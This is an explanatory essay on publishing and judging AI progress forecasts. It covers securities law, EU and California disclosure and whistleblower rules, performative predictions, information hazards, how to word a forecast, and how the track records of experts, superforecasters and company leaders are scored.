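Investors often sue when a company's forecast turns out wrong. Since 1995 a federal law has protected listed companies from many of these suits. It covers *forward-looking statements*, such as revenue projections or product plans, if the company labels them and names the specific things that could make them wrong. A generic warning such as "results may vary" is not enough. Even without adequate cautions, investors must show that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. To give these cautions on a podcast, a speaker has to say that the statement is a forecast, warn that results could differ materially, and point listeners to a written list of the risks.

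The protection doesn't apply to a company's first public offering. Investors can sue over a materially misleading prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. A company can still defend a forecast by showing that specific warnings accompanied it, but that defence comes from court decisions and is less certain.

An honest opinion is not illegal just because it proves wrong. But in *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a prospectus can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undermine it. For example, "We expect to automate most of our research by 2028" could be misleading if the company's own researchers had just concluded the opposite. Courts have also allowed suits against companies that warned a risk might happen when it already had.

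#### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic told investors that Claude accounted for 90% of its code. This is a claim about the past, so cautionary wording would not protect it if it were false. Anthropic also told investors that it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. That statement was partly a forecast, because it relied on models the company had yet to build, but the 1995 law did not protect it because Anthropic made it in connection with a first offering.

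Securities law may explain why investors heard more than readers of the previous day's safety report, which covered only one model. A company can be sued for leaving an important known trend out of its prospectus, just as it can for exaggerating, so an offering can lead it to disclose forecasts it would otherwise have kept private.

Now that its shares trade publicly, Anthropic also can't tell selected investors material facts that it hasn't made public. If a senior executive privately tells a fund manager that the next model is a huge improvement, the company generally has to tell everyone. It can still share results with an evaluator who has agreed to keep them confidential.

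Before the offering, Anthropic considered requiring all employees to sell their shares through plans set up in advance, according to Intelligize. Under SEC rules, an ordinary employee must normally wait at least 30 days after adopting such a plan before the first sale, and may not adopt one while aware of material nonpublic information. Intelligize points out that these plans don't stop an employee from betting on a release date.

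These laws give companies an incentive to use vague wording, though they don't require it, because a numerical forecast that turns out wrong is better evidence in court than a statement that something "could" happen. A company that publishes a forecast with a 60% probability, along with its assumptions and specific risks, should usually be in a stronger legal position than one that makes a confident promise without either.

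### Where the law asks for forecasts

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further and calls for AI companies to forecast their own progress. Signing is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, must divide serious risks into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

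The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies may draw on surveys and other developers' forecasts. They have to justify it and state their assumptions and uncertainties, which is close to what a careful forecaster would publish voluntarily. But the full document goes to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies have to publish a summary only where necessary, with sensitive details removed, so the public may never see the dates. Companies also define their own tiers, so estimates from two companies may not be comparable.

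California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from models used internally. The summaries are due quarterly or on another reasonable schedule set by the company, and they are exempt from public-records requests. The law does not require forecasts, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's models, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The largest developers can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. An honest forecast that there is little danger should be legal, but one that contradicts the company's own tests might not be.

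#### Who can report a danger

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, even if it turns out to be wrong.

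The law protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The law does not cover disclosures to journalists, on social media, or to independent evaluators such as METR, so it is little help in disputes like the one over the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed.

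Engineers with other jobs have to rely on more general laws. California protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency. Federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official solely to report a suspected violation. The SEC also forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from contacting it about possible securities violations. None of these laws clearly covers someone who only believes that AI is advancing dangerously fast, because a timeline alone is neither a specific danger nor a violation.

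### How the rules treat four cases

Suppose an AI company in California sold its first shares a year ago and is about to release a new model.

An engineer posts "Clear your calendars for Thursday." She hasn't traded, and a general post that brings her no personal benefit is unlikely to count as an illegal tip. But she has probably broken her confidentiality agreement, because readers who know where she works can guess what she means, and the company could dismiss her for it. If she had posted around the time of a share offering, the company's lawyers would also have worried about illegal publicity.

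Her colleague tells no one the release date but bets $500 that it will be Thursday. Using the secret for personal gain breaks a policy like OpenAI's and could lead to fraud charges. The small stake makes prosecution less likely but doesn't make the bet legal. If he gives the date to a friend who bets instead, both could be in trouble.

A chief executive might say on a podcast that there is a 60% chance AI will do most of her company's research by 2028. She has considerable legal protection if she believes the estimate, gives the required warnings and isn't hiding contrary evidence. She must not support the estimate with a new model's unpublished results, because a podcast may reach too few investors to count as public disclosure. A junior researcher who gave the same estimate as a personal opinion would mainly be limited by his employer's policy.

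Suppose a safety researcher finds that a new model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and that managers plan to release it without the safeguards the company has promised. If she reports this to the attorney general, SB 53 protects her as long as her belief is reasonable, even if she turns out to be wrong, and her confidentiality agreement can't lawfully stop her. She should still take only the documents she needs, because the protection doesn't cover copying everything she can open. Sending the same warning to a newspaper might be just as justified, but she would have much less legal protection.

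## Deciding whether to publish, and how to word it

A forecast that is legal, well argued and free of confidential information can still do harm once people act on it. Staying silent can also do harm if it leaves people unprepared. A forecaster therefore has to consider how readers will respond, both when deciding whether to publish and when choosing the words.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

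In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could reliably forecast the economy, because people would react to any authoritative forecast and so change the result. Researchers now call this effect *performativity*. It can make a prediction more or less likely to come true, and *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, and the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and the traffic gets heavier.

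A forecast about AI could have either effect. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of automating most AI research by the end of 2028 if nobody publishes a forecast.

- *Investors respond.* They buy more computing power, and every 10 percentage points in the published forecast add 2 points to the real chance. Publishing 60% raises the chance to 72%, so the forecast is too low. Publishing 75% raises it to exactly 75%.
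- *Governments respond.* They slow development, and every 10 points in the forecast take 5 points off the real chance. Publishing 60% cuts the chance to 30%, so the forecast defeats itself. Publishing 40% cuts it to exactly 40%.

In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a forecast can always allow for its own effect in this way, provided that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome. Political responses may be more abrupt. For example, governments might ignore any forecast up to 50%, leaving the chance at 60%, but respond to a higher one with a ban that cuts the chance to 10%. No published number would then be right.

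In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions affect events, but adds that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. As a crude example, a forecaster with many questions like the last one could publish 50% for a random four-fifths of them and 51% for the rest. Half the events would then happen, close to the rate forecast, but readers wouldn't learn what a ban could achieve.

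Perdomo and colleagues brought performativity into machine learning in 2020. They judge a predictive model by its errors in the world that exists after people start using it. A model can therefore do well by predicting better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *learning*, or by changing the world to fit the prediction, which they call *steering*. An AI company that predicts an automated researcher by 2028 can steer by hiring people and buying computing power to make the prediction come true, while an independent forecaster can only try to persuade others.

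People disagree about how much independent forecasters influence events. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, who works on the social effects of AI, criticises *AI 2027* for making its story seem inevitable. She reports Kokotajlo's reply that the authors did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy and did not expect to have that much influence, but she thinks he underestimates that influence. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in its first weeks, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. But investors have stronger reasons than a website to invest in AI. By Wiblin's figures, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700% in the first half of 2026. One more independent forecast probably has little effect on their decisions. It may matter more to governments, which have less information of their own.

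If a forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, and governments read it and slow development, the forecast becomes void rather than wrong. But this assumption doesn't address the forecast's effect on investors.

### Openness and restraint

People outside AI companies would have to live with the results of rapid AI progress, but they usually hear about it last. Kokotajlo told Huang that there are "no adults in the room", so a broad public conversation is better than relying on a few powerful people. If independent forecasters kept quiet, company leaders would still make forecasts and act on them, and nobody outside could challenge their reasoning.

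Publishing results lets outsiders challenge them, which improves the evidence. Anthropic reported that in 64% of a set of cases, Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better research direction than the one staff had taken. Wiblin praised the company for publishing such data, but pointed out that the set included only cases in which the staff had already gone wrong. In cases where the staff thought they had chosen well, the model had a better idea only 20% of the time.

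*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) provides the vocabulary for the opposing case. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody to cause it. Several of its categories apply to AI forecasts. An *idea hazard* arises when a general idea, or sometimes just the knowledge that something is possible, is enough for a capable developer to work out the details. An *attention hazard* arises when someone saves others a search by pointing to one promising idea among many that are already public. A *competitiveness hazard* arises when a rival learns something that strengthens its position. A forecast that AI research will soon speed up because of one particular training method could create all three.

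Another argument for restraint is political. Lifland and colleagues warn that China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, which they give as a reason to pause. An official who believes the forecast but doubts that a pause will happen could conclude that America must go faster. Jessica Dai, who interviewed Huang, compares this with the early Cold War, when each side saw the other's actions as escalation and responded in ways that caused more.

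Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so it leaves out harm from failed forecasts. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) compares today's AI forecasters with Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in *The Population Bomb* that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. Half a century later, critics still use that failure against people who use computer models to warn of disaster. A failed warning about 2027 could make a correct warning about 2031 harder to believe.

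Bostrom did not try to weigh these harms against the benefits of information, and he noted that clumsy suppression often backfires. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after the government tried to ban it. He also described a drawback of excessive caution. If serious researchers avoid a subject because it attracts cranks, only the cranks will be left working on it.

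For most forecasts of how fast AI will progress, the case for publishing is stronger than the case for withholding. AI companies already have better information about the pace of progress than any forecaster could give them, but the public does not. If the reasoning behind a forecast points to a method that competitors have overlooked, the forecaster can leave that reasoning out. The risk to credibility is a reason to give honest probabilities, because a forecaster who gave an event a 40% chance has not raised a false alarm if it doesn't happen.

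### Are company forecasts mainly marketing?

*Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026) reports that the critic Paris Marx has called stories of an AI apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI companies' products and distracts from ordinary harms. The timing of companies' warnings can also look suspicious. In June 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies had called for a global slowdown, released flagship models and filed to sell shares within the same fortnight.

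In its prospectus, Anthropic asked investors to see their purchase as a chance to take part in something greater. Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review* argues that the company presents its technology as mysterious and dangerous while insisting that only Anthropic can be trusted to control it. 观察者网 published his essay in Chinese translation as *Anthropic，以“救世主”为名粉饰万亿野心* (2026). Carpenter (2026) points out in *AI’s exciting investment opportunity* that the prospectus's risk factors run from page 26 to page 120. Their length proves little, because companies that sell shares have to disclose their risks.

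Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, objects that readers should treat many insiders' forecasts as design documents. Recht (2026), in *The Reverent in the Right*, accepts that Anthropic has remade software engineering, which none of the sceptics he recommends would have expected. But automated coding was already in the company's 2021 pitch, so he credits it with carrying out a plan rather than with foresight. Forecasting what one plans to build is a form of steering. Readers can still learn from a company's plans what it will build, especially if it has carried out earlier ones, but they learn much less about employment or politics, which the company does not control.

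Whether the forecasts are *mainly* marketing is a question that evidence can help to answer:

| Evidence | If they are mainly marketing | If they are sincere | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimates | More cautious than the public ones | About the same | In August 2026 Anthropic's private estimate of its AI speed-up was more precise and sounded bolder |
| Outsiders who see the data | They find less progress than the company suggests | They broadly agree | METR's staff expected no great acceleration at Anthropic, then found one |
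| Timing | Forecasts get bolder before the company raises money | Timing follows the evidence | The events of June 2026 fit the first, but a fair test needs every forecast and funding round |
| Unwelcome forecasts | The company keeps them quiet | The company publishes them | Companies do warn of catastrophe, though such warnings also make their products sound powerful |

The first two rows and the public reaction both count against the strong version of the objection. In *AI's great divergence*, Basu (2026) describes AI leaders' mix of utopian promises and warnings of mass unemployment as disastrous messaging that has helped fuel a revolt against data centres. If this messaging was meant as a sales campaign, it was a poor one. But companies can still be selective about which sincere forecasts they publish.

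The best evidence would be the forecasts companies use to set their own budgets. The EU's AI Office could also compare the estimates companies give it under the Code of Practice with what their executives say in public.

### How to word a forecast

A range matters more than any other detail, because readers remember a single date as a promise. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why their most likely date for AGI was earlier than their median. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of delaying AI, a story about the most likely course of events leaves out all three. But if the three are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one will cause a delay. A note about the difference between the most likely date and the median was added to the front page of *AI 2027* in November 2025, more than seven months after publication, when many readers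 had already seen the title.

Forecasters should also give their model's result separately from their overall view. Recht complains that computers lend forecasts "illusory objectivity through charts, numbers, and simulations", and separate figures show readers how much of a forecast comes from judgement instead of the model. One critic of *AI 2027* found that part of its timelines model would predict AGI within a few years even if the starting point were "a sloth with an abacus". The authors replied that nobody should apply the model to such a case, but admitted they had built that part quickly and should have made its influence clearer. Separate figures also help people who combine forecasts avoid counting the same evidence twice.

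A forecast's condition belongs at the start of the main sentence, where an editor is less likely to cut it. Lifland and colleagues put "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" in brackets at the end of their main sentence. Their title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", has no condition and sounds much surer than the text. Basu then reported, without the condition, that the group expects machines to surpass the best human AI researchers next year. In the next item, he reported Paul Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and kept its condition, that development continues at its current pace.

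Basu also mentions that Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board. Forecasters should disclose such ties themselves, along with shares, funders and any policy they campaign for, so that readers can decide how much to discount what they say. Someone whose shares would rise if investors believed the forecast should disclose that, even if they have already said "These are my personal views". Forecasters should also disclose their bets, though these can also show how confident they are. For example, Kokotajlo and colleagues announced that they would pay a sceptic $100 if no AI reached their "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028, and would receive $100 if one did.

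A forecaster who has changed her mind should give the old number, the new one and the main reason for the change. Otherwise readers can't tell whether she is responding to new evidence or a change of mood. Wiblin observes that moods about AI have swung wildly since 2021, somewhat independently of the technology. He began his July 2026 review by saying that his previous one "might just be the worst-timed thing I've ever published", because it had explained why experts' timelines were getting longer just as they began to shorten. Readers have more reason to trust the new review because he admits this and then goes through the evidence item by item.

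Inviting correction works best when a forecast is specific. *AI 2027* offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios, and the criticism of its timelines model came from a reader who had examined the published method. Huang would also want a forecast to show which decisions could change the outcome. One of her friends in AI safety found the scenario depressing, and discouraged readers are less likely to try to change the outcome.

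All these qualifications can obscure the forecast. Buck Shlegeris wrote in November 2026 that there was perhaps a 20% chance that, within a year, AI misalignment would stop people from living normally, for example because they were dead. wennerberg complains that Shlegeris buried this under "paragraphs of dry qualifiers". Forecasters can avoid this by putting the event, probability, date and condition in the first sentence and everything else after it.

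### What a summary can leave out

Careful wording in a long report does not help readers who see only the summary. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published on 23 February 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, in 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. In its blog post, the Institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

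Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that many superforecasters expected AI to win early because they thought the test favoured it. The human score came from a single exercise in 2024, and the AI systems answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. The organisers also test several systems every two weeks, so one might eventually pass by luck. If each attempt had a 2% chance of a lucky pass, the chance of at least one in 50 independent attempts would be 64%.

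The Institute's full report included these doubts. The blog post said only that people debated the milestone's significance. The post's dates were correct, but "bullish" suggested that superforecasters had a high opinion of AI's judgement, which many of them did not. One more clause would have fixed this: "though many of them think this would prove little, because the test favours AI".

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute, and its own summary is open to a similar complaint. It says superforecasters were "almost 50% more accurate" than the nearest AI on questions taken from prediction markets, where they scored 0.40 and the AI scored 0.59 (lower is better). The AI's score was almost 50% worse than theirs, but Good Judgment could equally have described the superforecasters' score as 32% better. Specialised AI systems have since caught up with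 the best humans on standard questions.

### One forecast, before and after

Suppose an engineer at an AI company wants to post this:

> We'll have AI doing all our research by next year. People are not ready.

"We" makes it sound like her employer's plan, and readers can't tell whether she has seen something confidential. She also gives no probability and doesn't mention her shares. If her employer allows personal forecasts and she can make her case from public evidence, she could write this instead:

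> Unless somebody deliberately slows AI development, I think there is a 40% chance that by the end of 2027 at least one company will have AI that does AI research better than the best human team could without AI. My 80% range runs from spring 2027 to 2040. I see a one in four chance of a deliberate slowdown, which lowers my overall estimate to about 30%. Extrapolating public data gives 55%. I go lower because most of the data come from one company. In August I said 20%, and METR's November report is the main reason I changed my mind. I work at an AI company and own shares in it. This is my own view, and I have used only public evidence. The outcome depends on decisions, especially on the rules for letting AI build its successors. My calculation and the rule for judging this forecast are below. I welcome corrections.

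## Scoring forecasts and using track records

The engineer's rewritten post gives an event a 40% chance and includes a rule for deciding, at the deadline, whether it happened. Readers can't tell from that one outcome whether 40% was a good estimate, because events correctly given a 40% chance still don't happen six times in ten. To judge the forecaster, they need many of her forecasts and a fair way to score them together.

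### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and checking it takes a lot of forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated person makes ten unrelated forecasts at 70%, anything from five to nine successes is normal.

Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose 50 of 100 events happen. Ann gives every event a 50% chance. Ben gives 80% to 50 of the events, of which 40 happen, and 20% to the other 50, of which 10 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts distinguish the likelier events from the less likely ones. The Brier score, for which lower is better, reflects this difference by giving Ann 0.25 and Ben 0.16.

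The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but publishes *q*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest, and so best, when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, and 0.25 if she exaggerates to 90%.

AI Digest's survey provides some real forecasts to score. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of several risks from its models by the end of 2025. OpenAI raised three of them:

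| Risk rating | Median forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from medium to high | 30% | 0.49 |
| Models acting autonomously, from low to medium | 65% | 0.12 |

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Most of the error comes from the question about weapons. According to Epoch AI, respondents correctly doubted that models would invent truly new threats, but they also doubted that models could give meaningful help to people with only basic training, and such help was enough for a high rating.

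Three questions provide very little evidence, however. If OpenAI had not changed the weapons rating, the same forecasts would have scored 0.12, which looks impressive. The questions are also linked, so their results are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. One company rates the same models on all three risks, and a single strong model could lead it to raise every rating at once. The median forecasts imply a 12% chance that all three ratings would rise if the questions were independent, and a 30% chance if they were as closely linked as those forecasts allow.

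Scores are also hard to compare when people answer different questions, since anyone can get a nearly perfect score by forecasting things that are almost certain. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench therefore adjusts its Brier scores for question difficulty and converts them to a scale on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

Many public forecasts don't include a probability, so graders can only count successes. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit earns half a point. Half points make a bigger difference for its latest ten predictions (two hits, five partial hits and three misses), raising the rate from 20% to 45%.

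### What 421 people expected of 2025

AI Digest recruited its 421 respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media. Most had some experience in AI but were early in their careers. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so this group should have been especially likely to overestimate a year of AI progress.

Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of those ranges should have contained the answer.

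| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
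| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The respondents forecast most of the benchmarks well. Their Cybench forecasts were much too low, partly because some thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous. They were further off on the real-world questions. Revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, and even people who expected AI to transform the world had not expected customers to pay for it so quickly. But they expected the public to worry about technology roughly three times as much as it did.

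Some of the accuracy was luck. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30% too low among respondents who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. Their combined forecast was 40%, which was almost exactly right.

Across all seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the result. That looks like excellent calibration, but only about a third of respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones. The 906 ranges also cover only seven outcomes, so one surprise, such as the growth in revenue, makes many respondents wrong at once.

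Other groups have been far more overconfident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was how AI would rank in a programming contest by 2027. Readers could have answered "between 0% and 100%", but their ranges were so narrow that at most half can be right, whatever happens.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

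Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly by forecasting politics and world events. To see how they would do on other subjects, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, which rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

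By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been settled. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
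| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters have a Brier score of 0.82 and the specialists 0.58, both much worse than they would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

But the superforecasters and the specialists both expected too much progress in climate technology, so neither group simply underestimates new technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the specialists' was 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

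Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which expecting little change is a good strategy. A habit of expecting little change probably explains why superforecasters do well on world politics and badly on AI benchmarks.

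Taking the median of everyone's answers greatly improved accuracy but still did not beat extending the trend. Readers should therefore compare a panel's median for a benchmark with the trend line before trusting it.

The Institute's later survey series, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, shows the same error. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved just one each, though together they had solved three. The jump was therefore less dramatic than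 the percentages suggest, but the experts had still expected it to take five years.

An analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that participants in an earlier tournament with cash prizes on the forecasting site Metaculus had also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

### What AI researchers expected in mathematics

The largest error came from people who build AI systems, whose median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that all respondents to that December 2024 survey had published at leading AI conferences or journals. Even if the Navier–Stokes solution fails its formal validation, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that the Riemann hypothesis was resolved on 20 November 2026. A strict grader could argue that a person helped with that proof,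 but this would hardly excuse an error of decades.

Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are unusually optimistic about the field. That cannot explain this error, which was in the opposite direction. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues also checked the 2023 survey in the same series for this problem and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates.

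Knowing how AI works evidently doesn't make someone good at predicting when it will reach a milestone. In the 2023 survey, researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. A year of research could not have brought the milestone 13 years closer, so at least one of the two dates must have been a poor estimate.

Researchers' earlier record was better. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 survey of 352 researchers on 32 milestones and judged their overall view of the pace of progress "just right". The researchers may have judged the old pace reasonably well and then failed to notice how much it had changed.

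### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared the groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He rated the *AI 2027* scenario among the most accurate forecasts, although its events were arriving somewhat late.

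Forecasters underestimated progress outside benchmarks too. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters on the Institute's panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

Todd was also grading his own forecasts, since he had joined the panel in August 2025. Three of the results fell within his stated ranges, and two came much sooner than he had expected. He had forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026, but by his figures the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. He says he erred because he had often split the difference between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and because he had not appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take as much progress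 as going from 10% to 20%.

His ranking of the groups does not hold for every question. Superforecasters gave the earliest date, 2028, for AI to beat them on ForecastBench. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters. All the groups again seem to have predicted too late a date, but the superforecasters came closest on the subject they knew best.

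Although outsiders underestimated the industry's revenue, at least one company overestimated its own. OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below its earlier projections in October 2026, according to a TechCrunch report cited in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Todd and most other forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic growth yet.

### Why another scorecard fails the company leaders

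The AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades public predictions, reports much worse results. Its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists one hit and four misses among five settled forecasts. Company leaders made three of the missed forecasts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

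Part of the difference comes from which claims each scorecard includes. The Ledger covers the "loudest" predictions, which usually get attention because they are extreme. The surveys Todd uses for the other groups are mostly about quantities with a steady trend, while the leaders' failed predictions are about jobs and general intelligence.

The two also treat lateness differently. Suppose an executive predicts that something will happen in six months, and it takes 12. The Ledger would record a miss, while Todd would say the executive had the direction right but was six months too early. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would often fail the Ledger's test. If each date is the forecaster's median, half the events should come later, and someone with five such forecasts would have a 19% chance of missing at least four. Four misses out of five are therefore only weak evidence of bias.

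Some of the verdicts also depend on how the forecast was worded. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that medical schools should stop training them. The Ledger grades this by the number of radiologists, which rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That increase shows his advice was bad, but it doesn't show whether the software could read scans better than a doctor. Altman's forecast is hard to grade because he wrote only that the first agents "may" join the workforce in 2025.

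The Ledger's one hit illustrates the opposite problem. It credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16%, while Paul Christiano, who had a bet with him, gave it 8%. Yudkowsky deserves credit for taking the possibility more seriously than Christiano did, but "hit" suggests he expected it to happen.

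The open verdicts can change quickly too. In mid-August the Ledger listed 12 forecasts, with one on track. Three weeks later it listed 11, with three on track.

Greenblatt at Redwood Research compares the probabilities that forecasters gave to the actual outcome. He interprets Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code in "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance within six months, which leaves a 35% chance that it would take longer, as it did. Greenblatt had expected the forecast to fail. If he had given that an 80% chance, he would have put 2.3 times as much probability as Amodei on the actual outcome. Forecasters often express such ratios in *bits*, where one bit is a factor of two, and Greenblatt estimates that he won by a little over one bit. Describing the result as a modest win for Greenblatt seems fairer than just saying that Amodei's forecast "missed", since it was a single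 forecast.

The technology blog Daring Fireball marked the anniversary of Amodei's prediction on a calendar, expecting the prediction to look ridiculous by then. *Claim Chowder* (2026), the blog's follow-up, instead concluded that Amodei had not been exactly right, but mainly because he had put it too simply.

### Does "six months" mean six to 18?

Todd's rule is that the real wait is one to three times as long as the leader says. The table applies this rule to six statements by company leaders and Eric Schmidt.

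| Statement | Time allowed | Latest date under Todd's rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2024: AI smarter than any single human | 12 months | December 2027 | Not yet |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents join the workforce | 12 months | January 2028 | True on a loose reading |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | 3 to 6 months | September 2026 | Apparently true at Anthropic in September 2026; no comparable figure for all code |
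| Schmidt, April 2025: AI replaces most programmers | 12 months | April 2028 | Not yet |
| OpenAI, autumn 2025: an automated research intern | 11 months | Summer 2028 | On time, by OpenAI's own account |
| Amodei, January 2026: AI does most or all of a software engineer's work | 6 to 12 months | January 2029 | Not yet |

Only the forecast about code has reached its latest date, and on a narrow reading it passed in the final month. Greenblatt thought Amodei was too optimistic and expected nine to 15 months, but he was probably slightly too optimistic too. OpenAI's goal fits the rule easily. None of the other statements can break the rule for at least another year.

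Another weakness of the rule is that Todd worked it out after seeing what had happened. Amodei's January 2026 statement, quoted in Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months*, is a better test because part of its window was still open when Todd wrote. If AI is doing most of what software engineers do by early 2029, the rule will have passed this test.

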